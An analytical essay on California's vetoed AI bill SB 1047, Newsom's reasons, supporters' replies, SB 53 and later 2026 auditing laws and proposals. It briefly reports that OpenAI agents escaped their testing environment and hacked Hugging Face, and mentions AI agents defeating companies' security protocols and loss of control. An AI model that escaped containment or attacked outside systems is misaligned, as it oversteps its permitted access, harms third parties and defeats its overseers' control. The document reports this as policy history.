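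Even a known interest may reveal little about someone's motives. Ron Conway, an investor and a major donor to Newsom, reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. Alexander, who was angry about the veto, admitted he could not tell whether Conway was protecting his AI investments or sincerely thought the bill would hurt innovation. Gorrell had no better way of knowing why Hendrycks supported the bill.

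## The veto and California's later AI laws

When the California Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, Hendrycks called the vote "a landmark moment for AI safety" and wrote that more powerful models called for "workable solutions to mitigate the risk of critical harm". His statement appeared in Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and again the next day in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The statement did not mention startups, open models or audits. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

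### Newsom's reasons

Supporters had pointed to the bill's $100 million threshold to reassure worried startups. Newsom made that threshold his main reason for rejecting the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous".

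He was right about what the bill covered. If a company had spent $5 million training a model on biological data, and the model proved very good at designing viruses, SB 1047 would have required no safety plan, test or audit for it. The state agency would have had no power to close this gap.

Wiener could hardly have closed this gap either. A lower threshold would have put duties on the startups he had promised to leave alone. A rule based on what a model can do would avoid that problem in principle, but someone would have to test many small models to find out which ones it covers.

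In his "PR playbook" post in June, Hendrycks had predicted complaints that any particular number was arbitrary or would go out of date. Newsom raised a more basic doubt about whether cost and computing power were the right things to measure.

He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This objection resembles Andrew Ng's argument about applications and is just as weak when the misuse is deliberate. It also overstates the burden on ordinary uses, since a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill.

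Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not define the phrase but pointed to work by the US AI Safety Institute and to his own agencies' studies of threats to critical infrastructure.

Newsom agreed with Wiener on many other points, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. On the day of the veto, the Governor of California's office (2024) announced that a group of experts would advise the state, including Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against the bill.

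### The supporters' replies

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said Newsom had faulted a bill that "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Those criticisms are compatible, since a rule can miss some dangerous models and overburden the developers of others. Wiener's stronger complaint was that the governor's office had not raised its concerns while there was still time to amend the bill.

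He called any suggestion that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" because leading AI experts had helped to craft it. Expert support is not quite the same as evidence. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who backed the bill, gave a better answer in the comments on his blog post *Sad times for AI safety*. He imagined someone in 1939 who would consider only the proven harms of nuclear energy. That person would find a few cases of radiation poisoning and conclude that controls on enriched uranium were hysterical. Several readers objected that physicists had a theory of nuclear explosions, while nobody has a comparable theory of when AI becomes dangerous. Aaronson conceded that no theory predicts how much smarter models will get with more computing power, but he did not find this reassuring.

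Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly consisted of having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. The bill would also have banned releasing unreasonably risky models.

Aaronson called Newsom's explanation "disingenuous" and wrote that nobody on either side took it seriously. He added that many observers had expected Newsom to follow his political ambitions or his strongest lobbyists. Aaronson was inferring Newsom's motive, though Newsom was certainly under pressure. Eight of California's members of Congress had intervened in the debate over the bill, as Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" for its failure. Neither she nor Aaronson showed that lobbying had decided the veto.

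Aaronson also simplified the message by describing Newsom as objecting only that the bill did too little about small models. Newsom had openly worried about holding back innovation too. At least one of Aaronson's readers took the point about small models seriously, fearing that a law covering only large models would encourage companies to pack dangerous capabilities into smaller ones. The reader compared such a law to regulating nuclear reactors by their physical size.

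Hendrycks posted about the veto on X. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists his post among several that disappointed supporters could share, but does not quote it. The listing suggests that he was disappointed too, but doesn't show what he thought of Newsom's reasons. Nathan Calvin gave the CAIS Action Fund's official response, calling the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" with public safety.

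### What SB 53 kept

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Wiener was again the author, and in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* his office presented it as enacting the recommendations of Newsom's expert group. The signing announcement from the Governor of California (2025) described the law's incident reports, whistleblower protections and civil penalties.

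| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
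| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it, follow it and give public reasons for changes |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down the copies it controls | None |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No equivalent ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or immediately if people are in imminent physical danger |
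| Enforcement by the attorney general | Fines, damages and court orders | Civil penalties |

SB 53 is the best evidence for Aaronson's suspicion. It has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and its revenue test exempts small companies from most of its duties, so it would not cover the hypothetical $5 million virus-designing model either. If the gap for small models had been decisive in 2024, Newsom would have had good reason to veto SB 53 as well. It seems more likely that he minded SB 1047's burdens on developers more than its omissions, though he might reply that the gap matters less in a law that mainly collects information, since such a law gives the public less assurance.

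SB 53's revenue test also dealt with a complaint Wiener had never fully answered, about startups that could afford to train a covered model. A startup with plenty of investors' money but little revenue avoids most of the bill's requirements.

Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans, the part of SB 1047 that Mowshowitz considered its core. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government can check their claims. The report notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

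Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied them. SB 53 therefore can't be used to test two questions disputed in 2024, whether SB 1047's liability rules would have hurt startups and whether its duty of care would have kept companies from publishing their models' weights.

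### The hacks and laws of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho reports that state officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and that Wiener thought Newsom had made a mistake in choosing the narrower law over SB 1047.

Wiener had a reasonable case on reporting. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a covered model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm occurred. OpenAI could still have argued that an attack on one company did not raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The state would also have learned of the hack only afterwards, through a report due within 72 hours. Nobody can know whether SB 1047's tests and audits would have led OpenAI to contain its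 agents better.

Newsom signed two AI auditing bills on 9 September, the day Pho's article appeared. SB 813 provides for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI models for safety risks. The Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for them by January 2028. CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Unlike SB 1047, SB 813 does not require developers to hire an outside assessor. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, described the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. He also credited Newsom's expert panel with the idea of third-party assessment, so the panel did more than give the governor a way to delay regulation.

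The organisations in SB 813 will examine the models, which is closer to Gray Swan's work than to the PwC-style audits that Hendrycks had described in July 2024. This is not evidence of what he intended at the time. SB 813's timetable suggests that SB 1047's was optimistic, since SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, two years before the deadline for setting the criteria under SB 813's voluntary scheme.

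On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. He asked how California could require outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the safety plans under SB 53, a "kill switch", and reports on more kinds of incident, including loss of control. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) points out that some of these ideas came from SB 1047, which he had vetoed. The order did not impose any of them on developers.

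Supporters of SB 1047 can fairly treat the order as a late concession on audits and shutdown. But Newsom could say he had followed his own standard. He had asked for empirical evidence in 2024, and in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) he cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and cases of AI agents defeating companies' security protocols. Kuang described the order as a response to growing public alarm, which fits Aaronson's picture of a governor guided by politics. Either way, some of the evidence came from security failures at AI companies, and Aaronson had used his 1939 example to warn against waiting for that kind of proof. Newsom also left agencies to work out how a kill switch should operate, which had been among the hardest questions in 2024 for models that anyone can download.

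Governor Newsom's office announced its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight on 18 November. In early December, KQED reported that Newsom planned another executive order to let agencies "hit the ground running" on new AI safety bills before they passed.

By 7 December legislators had introduced several such bills. The Assure Act would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report. KTVU (2026) described a package that included emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker proposed the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would limit how much of their computing power the largest labs could devote to using AI to build better AI, and require monthly, independently verified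 safety reports, according to Focal News (2026).

These proposals go well beyond SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut down a model but left any order to stop work to the courts. After the veto, some of the bill's supporters warned that the industry would face a tougher bill next time. They were right, though the hacks of 2026 probably did more than the veto to bring that about. The Bonta–Becker bill also differs on whom to regulate. It would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which would exclude startups even more reliably than SB 1047's $100 million threshold. It would not address the small, specialised models that Newsom worried about in his veto message.
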